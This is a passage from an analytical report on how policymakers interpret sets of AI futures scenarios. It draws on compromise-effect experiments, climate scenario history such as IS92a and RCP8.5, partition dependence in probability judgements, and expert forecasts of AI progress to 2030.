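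The IPCC's 2007 assessment gave its main temperature projections for only the six illustrative scenarios out of the 40. Most of the complex climate models behind it had run only three: B1, A1B and A2.

Limits on computing time explain much of this. Each run of a complex climate model takes a lot of computing time, and research teams wanted to use the same scenarios so that they could compare their models. The IPCC's 2001 assessment also used a much simpler model, which could run 35 of the 40 scenarios and produced the well-known range of 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100. Scientists could therefore use a large set when each scenario took little computing time and they mainly wanted the range of results.

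A finance ministry that has to run a slow economic model for each AI scenario may face a similar limit. The climate example is less relevant to an official who only reads the scenarios, because she is limited by her own time and attention.

### Covering more futures without losing the reader

The case for larger sets is that small ones leave out futures that matter. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with another team's four scenarios for digital technology. One of the two axes runs from an active state to a laissez-faire one, but a government could be neither, for example if it planned the whole economy centrally. Roth and colleagues split each axis into two yes-or-no questions, which gives 16 combinations, though some, such as a policy that is both active and laissez-faire, may make little sense. They argue from logic and did not test whether readers could use the longer list.

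The British set has gaps of this kind, including a stall in AI progress and a world in which highly capable AI is little used. Adding both would bring the set to seven scenarios, raise the number of pairs of scenarios from 10 to 21, and raise the number of judgements needed to test six policies from 30 to 42. An extra scenario is worth this effort if it could change which policy an official prefers. The scenario in which AI is little used might do that for a labour ministry deciding how much retraining to fund.

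A ministry can also make room by dropping scenarios that nearly duplicate others for its purposes. A labour ministry, for example, could drop one scenario from each of its two near-identical pairs, add the two missing futures and still have five. But other departments would then be planning with a different set, which would make plans harder to compare across departments.

Keeping a set small does not ensure that anyone will use it. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center presented three scenarios to the center's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected the planners' scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced their existing assumptions, although some of the planners'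 ideas later influenced the center's strategy. The account comes from a NASA insider and covers a single case, but it involves public officials, unlike most of the evidence on set size. Officials may also shorten a set, as one health department did when it used three of five scenarios.

As a compromise, a layered set gives all readers a few main scenarios and adds variants for those who need more detail, such as the OECD's eight variants and the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings. Comparing every pair of OECD variants would take 28 comparisons, but comparing the four main scenarios and then the two variants within each takes only 10. The same approach reduces the comparisons among the centre's endings from 45 to 15.

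Testing a policy only in the main scenarios saves work, but the reader may miss a variant in which the policy could fail. For example, a transport ministry that tested a subsidy for driverless lorries only in Progress Continues would miss Digital-Only AI, a variant of that scenario in which the subsidy could fail. The IPCC's 40 scenarios were also arranged in layers, and much of the later work used only the top layer. Publishers can reduce this risk by stating beside each main scenario which kinds of policy readers should also test in the variants.

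## Whether readers take the middle scenario as the base case

Scenario planners often warn that readers given low, middle and high scenarios will plan on the middle one, even if the publisher says that none is more likely than the others. If readers chose at random, a third would pick the middle scenario, so the warning matters only if clearly more than a third do. Picking it is a misreading only if readers have no better reason than that it is in the middle.

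Some of the evidence comes from experiments on students and shoppers, which can isolate the effect of being in the middle. The rest comes from real scenario sets in climate, population and energy planning, where the middle scenario usually also differed from its neighbours in other ways, such as its name. Applying either kind of evidence to officials reading about AI takes some guesswork.

### The pull of the middle product

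Marketing researchers call the pull of the middle option the compromise effect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 marketing students to choose among products that differed in two features. Calculators with more functions, for example, were also more likely to need repair. Each student saw three neighbouring models from a line of five, so the same calculator was in the middle for some students and at one end for others. The shares choosing each model were:

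| Functions | Chance of repair within two years | Offered 8, 16 and 24 | Offered 16, 24 and 32 | Offered 24, 32 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5% | – | – |
| 16 | 3% | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 | 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 | 7% | – | 29% | 40% |
| 40 | 9% | – | – | 24% |

When the calculator with 16 functions was the middle option, 48% of the students chose it, but only 26% did when it was the simplest of the three. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases.

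In every group, more students chose the middle calculator than either of the others, but never a majority. The model with 24 functions was even chosen slightly more often as the most advanced of three than as the middle one. If officials behaved like these students, most of them would not choose the middle scenario, but a department that picked its one base case by a vote among three scenarios would end up with the middle one each time.

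Even an unavailable option affected students' choices. When Simonson offered only a 12-hour and a 14-hour battery, 43% of students took the 14-hour one, which was more likely to corrode. That share rose to 60% when the page also showed a 16-hour battery that was out of stock, and fell to 34% when it showed an unavailable 10-hour battery instead. An extreme scenario could have a similar effect. Ministries may be unwilling to plan on Take-Off, the British scenario in which AI surpasses experts, but including it could still make continued progress look moderate.

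In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky reported 22 further experiments, each with 100 to 220 students. In one, people choosing between a Minolta camera for $169.99 and a better one for $239.99 split evenly. When a third camera was added at $469.99, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera's overall share rose only seven points, from 50% to 57%, but its share among people who chose one of the two original cameras rose from 50% to 72%.

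A shopper might reasonably infer from the expensive camera that the middle one was better value than it had seemed. To test whether this explained the effect, Simonson and Tversky repeated the experiment after showing everyone the same five cameras. The effect persisted, so new information about the market can't fully explain it.

The middle option sometimes gained mainly at the expense of one end. Given three cassette players at $39.99, $64.99 and $149.99, 9% of students chose the cheapest, 48% the middle one and 43% the most expensive. The cheapest and the most expensive had been about equally popular when they were the only two on offer, so the middle player took its share mostly from the cheapest. In a similar test with binoculars, only 24% chose the middle pair, priced at $36, while 71% chose the most powerful pair.

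Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization, and speculate that people avoid the extreme on the feature they care about most. If this also applied to scenarios, a security agency that cared mainly about avoiding catastrophe might reject the mildest scenario but accept the most severe.

### Whether the effect would hold for officials

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) later pooled 142 experimental observations and confirmed that people chose middle options significantly more often than others, though the strength of the effect varied a great deal with the design of the experiment. The effect tended to be stronger when the options differed in more ways and when their features were not numbers, and scenarios usually meet both conditions. The size of the effect can also depend on how it is measured, as when the same camera gained seven points on one measure and 22 on another.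 Different measures could even lead to contradictory conclusions about what strengthens the effect.

In an earlier conference paper on the same question, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt found that participants' characteristics made little difference. That is mildly reassuring for anyone applying results from students to officials, though buying something for oneself differs from planning for a country.

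More realistic conditions often weaken the compromise effect. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 ways the set of options can influence a choice. The compromise effect was among the best supported, but most of the research used hypothetical purchases. In some studies the effect was weaker when people had to pay for what they chose, could decline to buy anything, or knew the product well. An AI specialist in a ministry may therefore be less susceptible than a generalist. But a budget office can rarely decline to choose a figure, and in some studies the effect was stronger when people had to choose.

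Officials also have to defend their decisions, and a middle option may seem the safest. Simonson tested this by telling some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. In a pilot study of 147 students, the compromise effect was significantly stronger in that group. In the larger study it was stronger by only 2.6 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The larger study was a weak test of accountability, however, because the students who were warned rated how likely they were to have to justify themselves at only 4.2 out of 10. A civil servant who expects questions from a parliamentary committee is under much more pressure, and the experiment can't show how she would respond.

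The size of the set may matter too. In a larger set, a fairly extreme option may no longer look extreme because another option lies beyond it. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 participants in total, in which people chose objectively more extreme products from larger sets. A reader of the five British scenarios might therefore plan on the fourth and still consider it a moderate choice.

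### Why a future is not a product

A scenario does not become more probable because it lies between two others, since the publisher decides where the ends are. If the OECD removed its lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, the middle of its set would move up to Progress Continues, but the prospects for AI would not change. Choosing the middle option makes more sense when buying a camera, because a shopper who is unsure how much she cares about price and quality gets a moderate amount of each. An official can't choose how fast AI advances, so taking the middle scenario as the base case is a claim about the world rather than a preference.

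Policymakers may plan for the middle scenario because it limits how wrong they can be, even if they don't think it the most likely. Suppose a labour ministry has three scenarios, in which 10,000, 50,000 or 90,000 workers will need retraining. If it provides 50,000 places, it will be off by at most 40,000 in any of the three scenarios, whereas a plan based on either extreme could be off by 80,000.

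The middle is the safest choice here only if a missing place costs as much as a spare one. If it costs three times as much, planning for 70,000 places keeps the worst possible cost lowest. The ministry would then have either 60,000 spare places in the low scenario or 20,000 missing places in the high one, at the same cost. An official who understood the costs would plan on a number that appears in none of the scenarios. So researchers can't learn what people believe by asking only which scenario they would plan on.

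Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, tested belief more directly. In a German laboratory, 379 people bid in an auction against an automatic opponent whose bid was random. The instructions said every bid in a given range, such as 1 to 100, was equally likely, and participants had to pass a test on this before continuing. They then divided 100 percentage points among five equal parts of the range to show how likely the opponent's bid was to fall in each. The correct answer was 20 for each part, and participants could earn more by reporting accurately.

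More than 72% of participants gave a different answer, and a majority reported a peak inside the range. In the basic version of the experiment, the average answers from the lowest part of the range to the highest were 12, 22, 30, 24 and 12. This is the closest experimental match to the scenario planners' warning, because participants had been told that no outcome was more likely and had shown that they understood.

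The lean towards the middle was fairly small, since participants gave the central part less than a third of the total. A base case can magnify it, because a budget can use only one scenario. An official who thinks the middle of five scenarios has a 30% chance may budget as though it were certain. The experiment used ranges of numbers, though, and readers may not treat five stories about AI as points along a line.

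A dislike of extremes also affects other estimates. People who estimate an unknown number often start from one they have already considered and adjust it too little, which is called anchoring. In one of the seven studies in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, participants were less likely to adjust by at least six units when six was the maximum than when they could adjust by up to 15. Six units looked extreme only because the researchers had set the limit there, and publishers set similar limits when they choose their lowest and highest scenarios.

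### How people read a range

Policymakers often receive a range instead of a set of scenarios, such as an estimate that AI will replace between 5% and 25% of jobs. They can't tell from the range alone whether 15% is more likely than 6%. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found across three studies that readers made very different assumptions about this. Readers were more likely to assume a roughly normal distribution, with most of the probability near the centre, if they were better with numbers or if the range came with a best estimate.

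Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, found a different pattern when they gave 200 students a town's average rainfall and a range, such as a 95% chance that a year's total would be within 12 inches of the average. The students then estimated the chance of narrower ranges. Those with better mathematical skills were more accurate overall, but were also more prone to treat every amount within the range as equally likely.

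The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since Rinne and Mazzocco told students the probability of the whole range and asked for quick, intuitive answers. In any case, a publisher can't rely on numerate officials to read a range in one particular way. If the range includes a best estimate, they are more likely to assume that values near the middle are the most probable, which may well be what the publisher intended.

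In two studies reported in *Seeing What You Want to See*, people's worldviews and motivations also influenced where in an ambiguous range they placed the probability. A minister who has promised rapid growth from AI might therefore favour a high scenario over the middle one, and a minister who has promised secure jobs might favour a low one. A clear statement of the correct interpretation weakened the effect in those studies, but participants in the auction experiment leaned towards the centre despite such a statement. Telling readers that no scenario is more likely than the others is probably worthwhile but unlikely to be enough.

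### When the publisher names a central case

Some official sets of projections include a middle one that planners are meant to use. The United Nations Population Division publishes low, medium and high population projections. The high projection assumes that women will have, on average, half a child more than in the medium one, and the low projection assumes half a child fewer. In the 2024 edition, these differences compound to give a world population in 2100 of about 7 billion in the low projection, 10 billion in the medium and 14 billion in the high.

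A planner can reasonably use the medium variant of the UN's population projections as her base case, because the UN calculates thousands of possible population paths and bases the medium variant on the middle of that distribution. The UN also attaches probabilities to these paths, and in the 2024 edition it gave an 80% chance that the world's population would peak before the end of the century. The middle scenario in an AI set has no such statistical support, even if it looks much the same in a table.

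The US Energy Information Administration singles out one projection by name rather than by placing it in the middle. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* contains a reference case, which generally assumes that current laws and regulations stay as they are, and side cases that assume, for example, higher oil prices or slower economic growth. The agency warns that its projections are not predictions, but the name and layout make the reference case the natural place to start.

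The US Department of Energy uses the reference case as its base case when it works out whether a new efficiency standard for appliances will save buyers money. It takes future energy prices from that case, then checks whether the conclusion changes in the cases for high and low economic growth. This is a reasonable way to use a base case, because the alternatives remain in the analysis. It is riskier when a law is likely to change, because the reference case leaves that change out.

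Officials may also adopt a central estimate because they see little else. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) found that the US Environmental Protection Agency often put its analyses of uncertainty in appendices, and that the summaries did not necessarily include the ranges of possible outcomes. An official who read only such a summary could adopt the central estimate without having any preference for the middle. Someone reading the finished plan couldn't tell whether the official had seen only that estimate or had seen the whole range and ignored most of it.

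### IS92a and the move to even numbers

Climate scenarios are a better test because their makers declined to say which was most likely. In 1992 the IPCC published six emissions scenarios, named IS92a to IS92f. Their annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from 4.6 to 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon. IS92a was the fourth lowest at 20.3 billion tonnes, just above IS92b at 19.1 billion.

IS92a became the standard scenario for research on the effects of climate change, although the IPCC recommended using all six IS92 scenarios. The IPCC's own reports helped give it that status. The summary of the 1995 assessment of climate science called IS92a the "mid-range" scenario and used it for a prominent projection of about 2°C of warming between 1990 and 2100.

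IS92a had advantages besides being the middle scenario, and these may also explain why readers took it as the base case. It was first in the list, and its assumptions were close to those of a scenario that the IPCC had called "business as usual" in 1990. Researchers also wanted a common scenario so that they could compare results. They may have settled on IS92a rather than IS92e, the highest, because it was in the middle, but the record can't confirm that.

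The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) based its 40 scenarios on four storylines with neutral names, A1, A2, B1 and B2. It used an even number of storylines to help avoid the impression of a central or most likely case. It stated no preference among the scenarios and gave none of them a probability.

The previous set also had an even number of scenarios, six, and readers still took the middle as the base case. The middle two scenarios can serve as one if they are nearly the same, as IS92a and IS92b were. Users can also drop scenarios until an odd number remains, as most climate modellers did when they ran only B1, A1B and A2. The warming in A1B fell between that in the other two.

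A later publication can also reintroduce names for scenarios. In 2009 the British government's climate projections presented three of the IPCC's scenarios to planners as Low, Medium and High emissions, with A1B as Medium. The projections did not identify which level of emissions was most likely. Local officials who used them still saw a scenario labelled as the middle one, whatever the original writers had intended. A minister who reads a briefing on AI scenarios instead of the report itself is in a similar position.

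### RCP8.5

The next set of climate pathways is the most important counterexample to the warning about middle scenarios. Researchers selected four, called RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. Each number is the pathway's approximate radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing measures how far human activity has upset the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. The experts who drew up the requirements again asked for an even number of pathways, so that users wouldn't take a middle one as the best estimate.

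Many researchers and journalists, and some policymakers, took the highest pathway, RCP8.5, as the base case rather than either of the two middle ones. They treated it as "business as usual" and presented its effects as what would happen if governments did nothing more about climate change.

The phrase "business as usual" came from the team that developed RCP8.5 as well as from careless readers. In 2011, Keywan Riahi and colleagues described their scenario as a relatively conservative business-as-usual case, with a large population, slow growth in incomes and high demand for energy. It was also the only one of the four pathways without policies to limit climate change, so anyone comparing action with inaction had to use it for inaction.

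The IPCC's 2014 synthesis report placed scenarios without additional efforts to limit emissions between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. RCP8.5 was therefore the top of the business-as-usual range, but many readers treated it as the whole range. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100, and considered it increasingly implausible.

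RCP8.5 also has defenders. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy argued in 2020 that total carbon dioxide emissions between 2005 and 2020 had been within 1% of the pathway. They found that, of the four pathways, it was the closest to the emissions expected by 2050 under current and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on emissions from land-use change, and that projected fossil fuel emissions were well below RCP8.5. The dispute is partly about which emissions to count, and a good match up to 2020 is weak evidence about coal use in 2100.

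Other defences of RCP8.5 don't require it to be likely. Strong warming makes it easier to distinguish the effects of greenhouse gases from natural variation in the weather. Engineers who design a dam or a sea wall need to know how it would perform in a bad outcome. Lower emissions could also cause more warming than expected, for example if thawing soils release more carbon. By 2021, the IPCC considered emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely, but it did not rule out high concentrations of greenhouse gases, because such feedbacks could raise them.

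These are good reasons to include RCP8.5 in a stress test, but not to treat it as the expected future. A coastal town could reasonably use it to find out when a sea wall would fail. If the town also used it to estimate the most likely cost of flooding, it would probably overstate that cost and could take money from other services as a result.

RCP8.5 shows that a scenario's position in the set does not always determine whether readers take it as the base case. The label "business as usual" may have mattered more, because it sounds like a description of what will happen unless someone intervenes. Experiments on labels give this some support. In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) found that describing uncertainty as high or low helped people notice information they might have overlooked in a more complex display. But some participants gave the labels too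 much weight and made choices inconsistent with their own values.

The evidence does not fully establish that researchers used RCP8.5 so often because of its label. It was the only pathway without climate policy and produced the clearest results, so they might have used it just as often under another name. The evidence is also mostly about scientists and journalists, whereas officials often encountered RCP8.5 after a researcher had chosen and described it.

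### Position and label in the AI sets

"Continues" is the middle of three capability trajectories in the British set of 2026, but Progress Continues is the third of four steps in the OECD set. A reader who took the middle scenario as the base case would choose "continues" in the British set, but the OECD set has no single middle, so they might choose Progress Slows there. A reader who went by the label might choose "continues" in both, because the word, like "business as usual", suggests that nothing unusual has to happen.

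A reader may also choose the continued progress scenario because she has looked at how quickly AI systems have improved and expects the trend to last, in which case she isn't misreading the set. Comparing how British officials and OECD readers use their documents would not distinguish between these explanations, because the documents also differ in length, detail and audience.

In the British set, the middle trajectory, "continues", contains both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so it doesn't provide a single base case. A labour ministry that chose this trajectory would still have to decide whether to plan for modest or severe job losses.

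Which scenario is in the middle also depends on which uncertainty the reader cares about. Open Frontier, in which AI capabilities progress slowly, is the middle British scenario when the set is ranked by displacement. Augmented Growth and Take-Off share the middle place when it is ranked by how widely organisations adopt AI. Two departments could each choose the middle scenario for their own subject and plan for very different levels of AI. This problem mostly did not arise in the compromise experiments, because the same product was in the middle on both of the features being compared.

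### An experiment that could separate them

None of the experiments described here gave officials a set of AI scenarios and varied their order or names. A researcher could run such an experiment with short versions of the four OECD scenarios. All participants would first read the four summaries, without names, so that everyone had the same information. This follows the check Simonson and Tversky made with the five cameras.

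The researcher would then randomly assign each official one of two sets of scenarios for a planning exercise. The lower set would contain Stalls, Slows and Continues, and the upper set Slows, Continues and Accelerates. Continues would have the same text in both sets, but it would be the top scenario in the lower set and the middle one in the upper set. Half of the officials in each group would see the OECD names, and the other half would see neutral names, such as the names of rivers.

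Everyone would read that the researcher had no view on which scenario was most likely. Each official would then choose a base case for a retraining budget, or decline to choose one, and give a reason. She would separately state how likely she thought each scenario was, so that the researcher could tell a cautious plan from a belief. The possible explanations predict different favourites:

| Main influence on the choice | Upper set, OECD names | Upper set, neutral names | Lower set, OECD names | Lower set, neutral names |
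|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Continues | Continues | Slows | Slows |
| Label | Continues | No clear favourite | Continues | No clear favourite |
| Prior belief that the trend will last | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The result would probably be a mixture, so the useful measure is how much the share choosing Continues differs between groups. The researcher should also shuffle the order of the scenarios on the page. Lang cites a study in which the compromise effect was stronger when the middle product was also displayed in the middle. A scenario's place on the page is also easier to change than its place on a scale of capability.

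Finding enough officials would be the main difficulty. To have an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance threshold, of detecting a difference between two groups as large as the one in the camera experiment (50% versus 72%), the study would need about 75 officials in each of the four groups, or 300 in all. A difference half as large would require about 320 in each group, or nearly 1,300 in all. A single ministry is unlikely to have that many people working on AI policy, but a government that already trains officials with scenarios could randomly assign the four versions across its courses and collect the answers over several years.

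## What readers assume about probabilities

The British set of June 2026 and the OECD set both leave out probabilities. The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihood is outside the scope of its work and that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues give uncertainty about how AI will develop as their reason. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions of when particular abilities would appear.

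Officials with fixed budgets have to decide how seriously to take each scenario. Climate scientists have argued since 2001 about whether publishers should attach probabilities to scenarios, and most of the arguments apply to AI. The evidence on what readers do without probabilities is weaker, because it comes mainly from climate research and from experiments on students. A few experiments involved policymakers, but they read about climate, foreign aid or national security. This research can suggest what might go wrong with AI scenarios, but not how often.

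### The argument between Schneider and the scenario writers

The IPCC gave no probabilities for the 40 emissions scenarios it published in 2000. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001). He argued that policymakers needed to know whether the highest projections were as likely as the middle ones to judge how serious the threat was, and that if the experts didn't tell them, readers would make their own, less informed guesses. He preferred explicit, admittedly subjective estimates from the people who understood the scenarios best.

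Schneider also pointed out that readers who treat every scenario as equally likely may not get the even spread of outcomes they expect. Warming depends both on emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them, and giving equal weight to every emissions scenario and every climate response produces more results near the middle. Similarly, every number on a die is equally likely, but with two dice a total of seven is six times as likely as a total of two.

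Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain world* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences can come from repeated observations, but nobody can repeat a century of social history. They feared that Schneider's approach would hide real uncertainty behind spurious expert opinion.

### Testing the two positions

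Schneider's prediction about readers was at least partly right. In the same year, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave 35 of the IPCC's scenarios equal weight in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* and calculated a 90% chance that the world would warm by 1.7 to 4.9°C between 1990 and 2100. They stated that they had weighted the scenarios equally, so other scientists could challenge the assumption, which is harder when an official makes it without saying so.

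In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later recalled that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the other man because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his own colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This is one man's recollection of one document, but the word "plausible" in a set of AI scenarios is at least as open to interpretation.

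The objection about repeated observations is less convincing, because people often make useful estimates for events that happen only once. Nobody can rerun an election, but a forecaster who gives 70% to many different events can check whether about 70% of them happen. Superforecasters earned their name in tournaments that scored them this way. Most of the questions concerned the next year or so, however, so good results are weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2100. They are somewhat better evidence of skill at forecasting 2030, and people who make forecasts for that year will at least be able to learn whether they were right.

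Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument is stronger where people can choose the outcome. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme develop this point in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004), noting that people may act on a forecast and so change what it describes. They conclude that the need for probabilities depends on the decision. A labour ministry in a small country can treat the speed of AI research as outside its control, but the American government could slow that research by law, so a probability that ignored its own decision would be of little use to it. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general, that an official who hears an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether her policy would change that chance.

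A scenario's probability also depends on how detailed it is. The chance that 2030 will match every sentence of Slow Burn, including a market correction in 2028, is close to zero. It is lower still because all the British scenarios assume that the UK government introduces no new AI policy. The probability of a broad group of futures, such as all those in which progress slows, would be more useful to an official. Hobbs and colleagues describe their four scenarios as broad classes, so it would make more sense to attach probabilities to them than to the British narratives.

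Others responded by trying to avoid the choice between precise probabilities and none. Robert Lempert and Michael Schlesinger argued in 2001 that governments should look for climate policies that work under many assumptions, which makes agreement on probabilities less important. Sarma and colleagues take the same view of AI. They note that military planners prepare for plausible, highly damaging attacks without first agreeing on their probability. This approach works well when preparation is cheap, as with a written emergency plan. It helps less when a treasury can't afford to prepare for every plausible scenario.

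A publisher could also use rough labels such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to present RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case, which would have corrected the most common misreading of that pathway. Kent's experience suggests that readers would still disagree about what "unlikely" meant, but probably less than they would with no label at all.

Climate researchers later collected the kind of expert judgements that Schneider wanted. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019), Emily Ho, David Budescu and colleagues asked experts to compare pairs of possible ranges for emissions in 2100, and worked out probabilities from the answers. The experts clearly did not consider all the ranges equally likely, but their judgements differed widely. Giving every range equal weight would therefore have misrepresented their views, as would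 reporting only an average.

### Hints of probability in the AI sets

Both AI documents discuss likelihood without giving figures. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A careful reader could conclude that the office considers this scenario less likely than Transformation Economy, in which two American companies supply the leading systems.

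The experts in the OECD paper expect rapid improvement in mathematics, programming and structured reasoning. That fits poorly with Progress Stalls, in which the most advanced systems barely improve, though the experts also call a plateau plausible. An official would therefore have some support in the text for giving Progress Stalls less than a quarter of the probability. But someone who read only the summaries would see four scenarios of similar length and no reason to think any of them more likely than the others.

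### How categories change probabilities

People estimating unfamiliar probabilities often start by giving each category they are shown an equal chance. They then adjust for what they know, but usually not enough. Psychologists call the result partition dependence, because the estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in four studies in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) that people's probability estimates lean towards an even division among the possibilities a question brings to mind. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, so an even division gives Sunday 50%. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be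 Sunday. This wording brings seven days to mind, so an even division gives Sunday about 14%. The two questions have the same correct answer, but estimates leaned towards 50% with the first wording and 14% with the second.

Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), studied a common way to get probabilities from experts, in which an analyst lists outcomes that cover every possibility and the expert gives each a probability. Across five studies, people's answers leaned towards equal probabilities for all the listed outcomes, whether these were separate events or ranges of a quantity. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. Leading specialists in decision analysis also showed it, despite their training in probability.

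An earlier experiment shows how much people can underestimate the causes a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without several of the main causes. To be consistent with the first group, they should have assigned about 47% to that category, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

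The car experiment is relevant to AI because scenario sets also leave out possible futures. A reader of the British set who tries to reserve some probability for a stall, or for very capable AI that few organisations use, will probably reserve too little. The set also has no category for other outcomes, which would remind her to consider them.

Money and competition do not reliably remove the bias. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues studied markets in which people bet on sports results and economic statistics. They found that prices also moved towards equal shares, and that splitting one outcome into several raised its total price. A ministry that took its AI probabilities from a prediction market could therefore get different numbers depending on how the market's operator had divided the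 outcomes.

### What equal weights would do to the AI sets

Suppose an official has no view about AI and gives every scenario in a document the same probability. The results depend on which document she has, and even on which page of it:

| What she weights equally | Stall or slowdown | Continuation | Acceleration or take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four OECD scenarios | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Five British scenarios | 40% | 40% | 20% |
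| Three British trajectories | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The evidence about AI is the same in every row, and only the division into scenarios differs. The chance of a take-off rises from 20% to 33% between two ways of counting the same British document. In the row for the five British scenarios, each of the first two columns covers two scenarios because the office wanted to show different social effects of similar AI. That choice has no bearing on how likely that AI is.

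Adding Augmented Growth in 2026 also changed the equal-weight figures. With only the other four scenarios, a take-off would have had 25% instead of 20%, and continued progress 25% instead of 40%. The OECD's eight variants happen not to change the figures, because each of its four scenarios has two.

The IPCC's scenarios had the same problem on a larger scale. Of its 40 scenarios, 17 belonged to the A1 storyline and only six to A2. Weighting the scenarios equally therefore gives A1 a probability of 42.5% and A2 15%, while weighting the four storylines equally gives each 25%.

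These calculations assume that officials weight scenarios equally, but no published study appears to have asked officials about this after they read an AI scenario set. The auction experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt it, because participants leaned towards the middle even when every range was equally likely. Officials might also move only partway towards equal weights. Suppose an official would give acceleration 10% on the evidence alone, and ends up halfway between that and an equal share. She would say 17.5% after reading the OECD set, 15% after reading the five British scenarios and nearly 22% after reading about the three trajectories.

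A policymaker can check her estimate of the chance of acceleration by making it before she looks at the set, or by repeating it with the scenarios grouped differently. If the figure changes a lot, she has little basis for it. The change may not affect her choice of policy, because some policies are worth having whether the chance is 15% or 22%.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute asked

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected the most direct expert judgements on scenarios for AI in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its standing panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. In the summer of 2025, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. On average, the experts gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

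The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but the experts had forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about the mistake, argues that this makes the figure unsuitable as evidence of how likely the experts think rapid progress is. The institute changed its wording, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version, in which 23% of panellists "will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

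The difference matters because two experts could give the same answer while holding very different beliefs. One might expect mixed evidence in 2030, with 23% of the panel voting for "rapid" progress and most of the rest for "moderate". She might be nearly certain that "rapid" won't win the vote. Another might see a 20% chance of an unmistakable acceleration, in which 95% of the panel would vote "rapid", and an 80% chance of something slower, in which 5% would. His average is also 23% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%). A ministry preparing for upheaval would want to know which view was more common among the experts.

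A later survey asked for probabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents judged how likely it was that a panel of experts would consider each scenario the best overall match for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. The scenarios were, in short:

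- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

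An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people did when they took the survey. The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it. The averages for three of the groups were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

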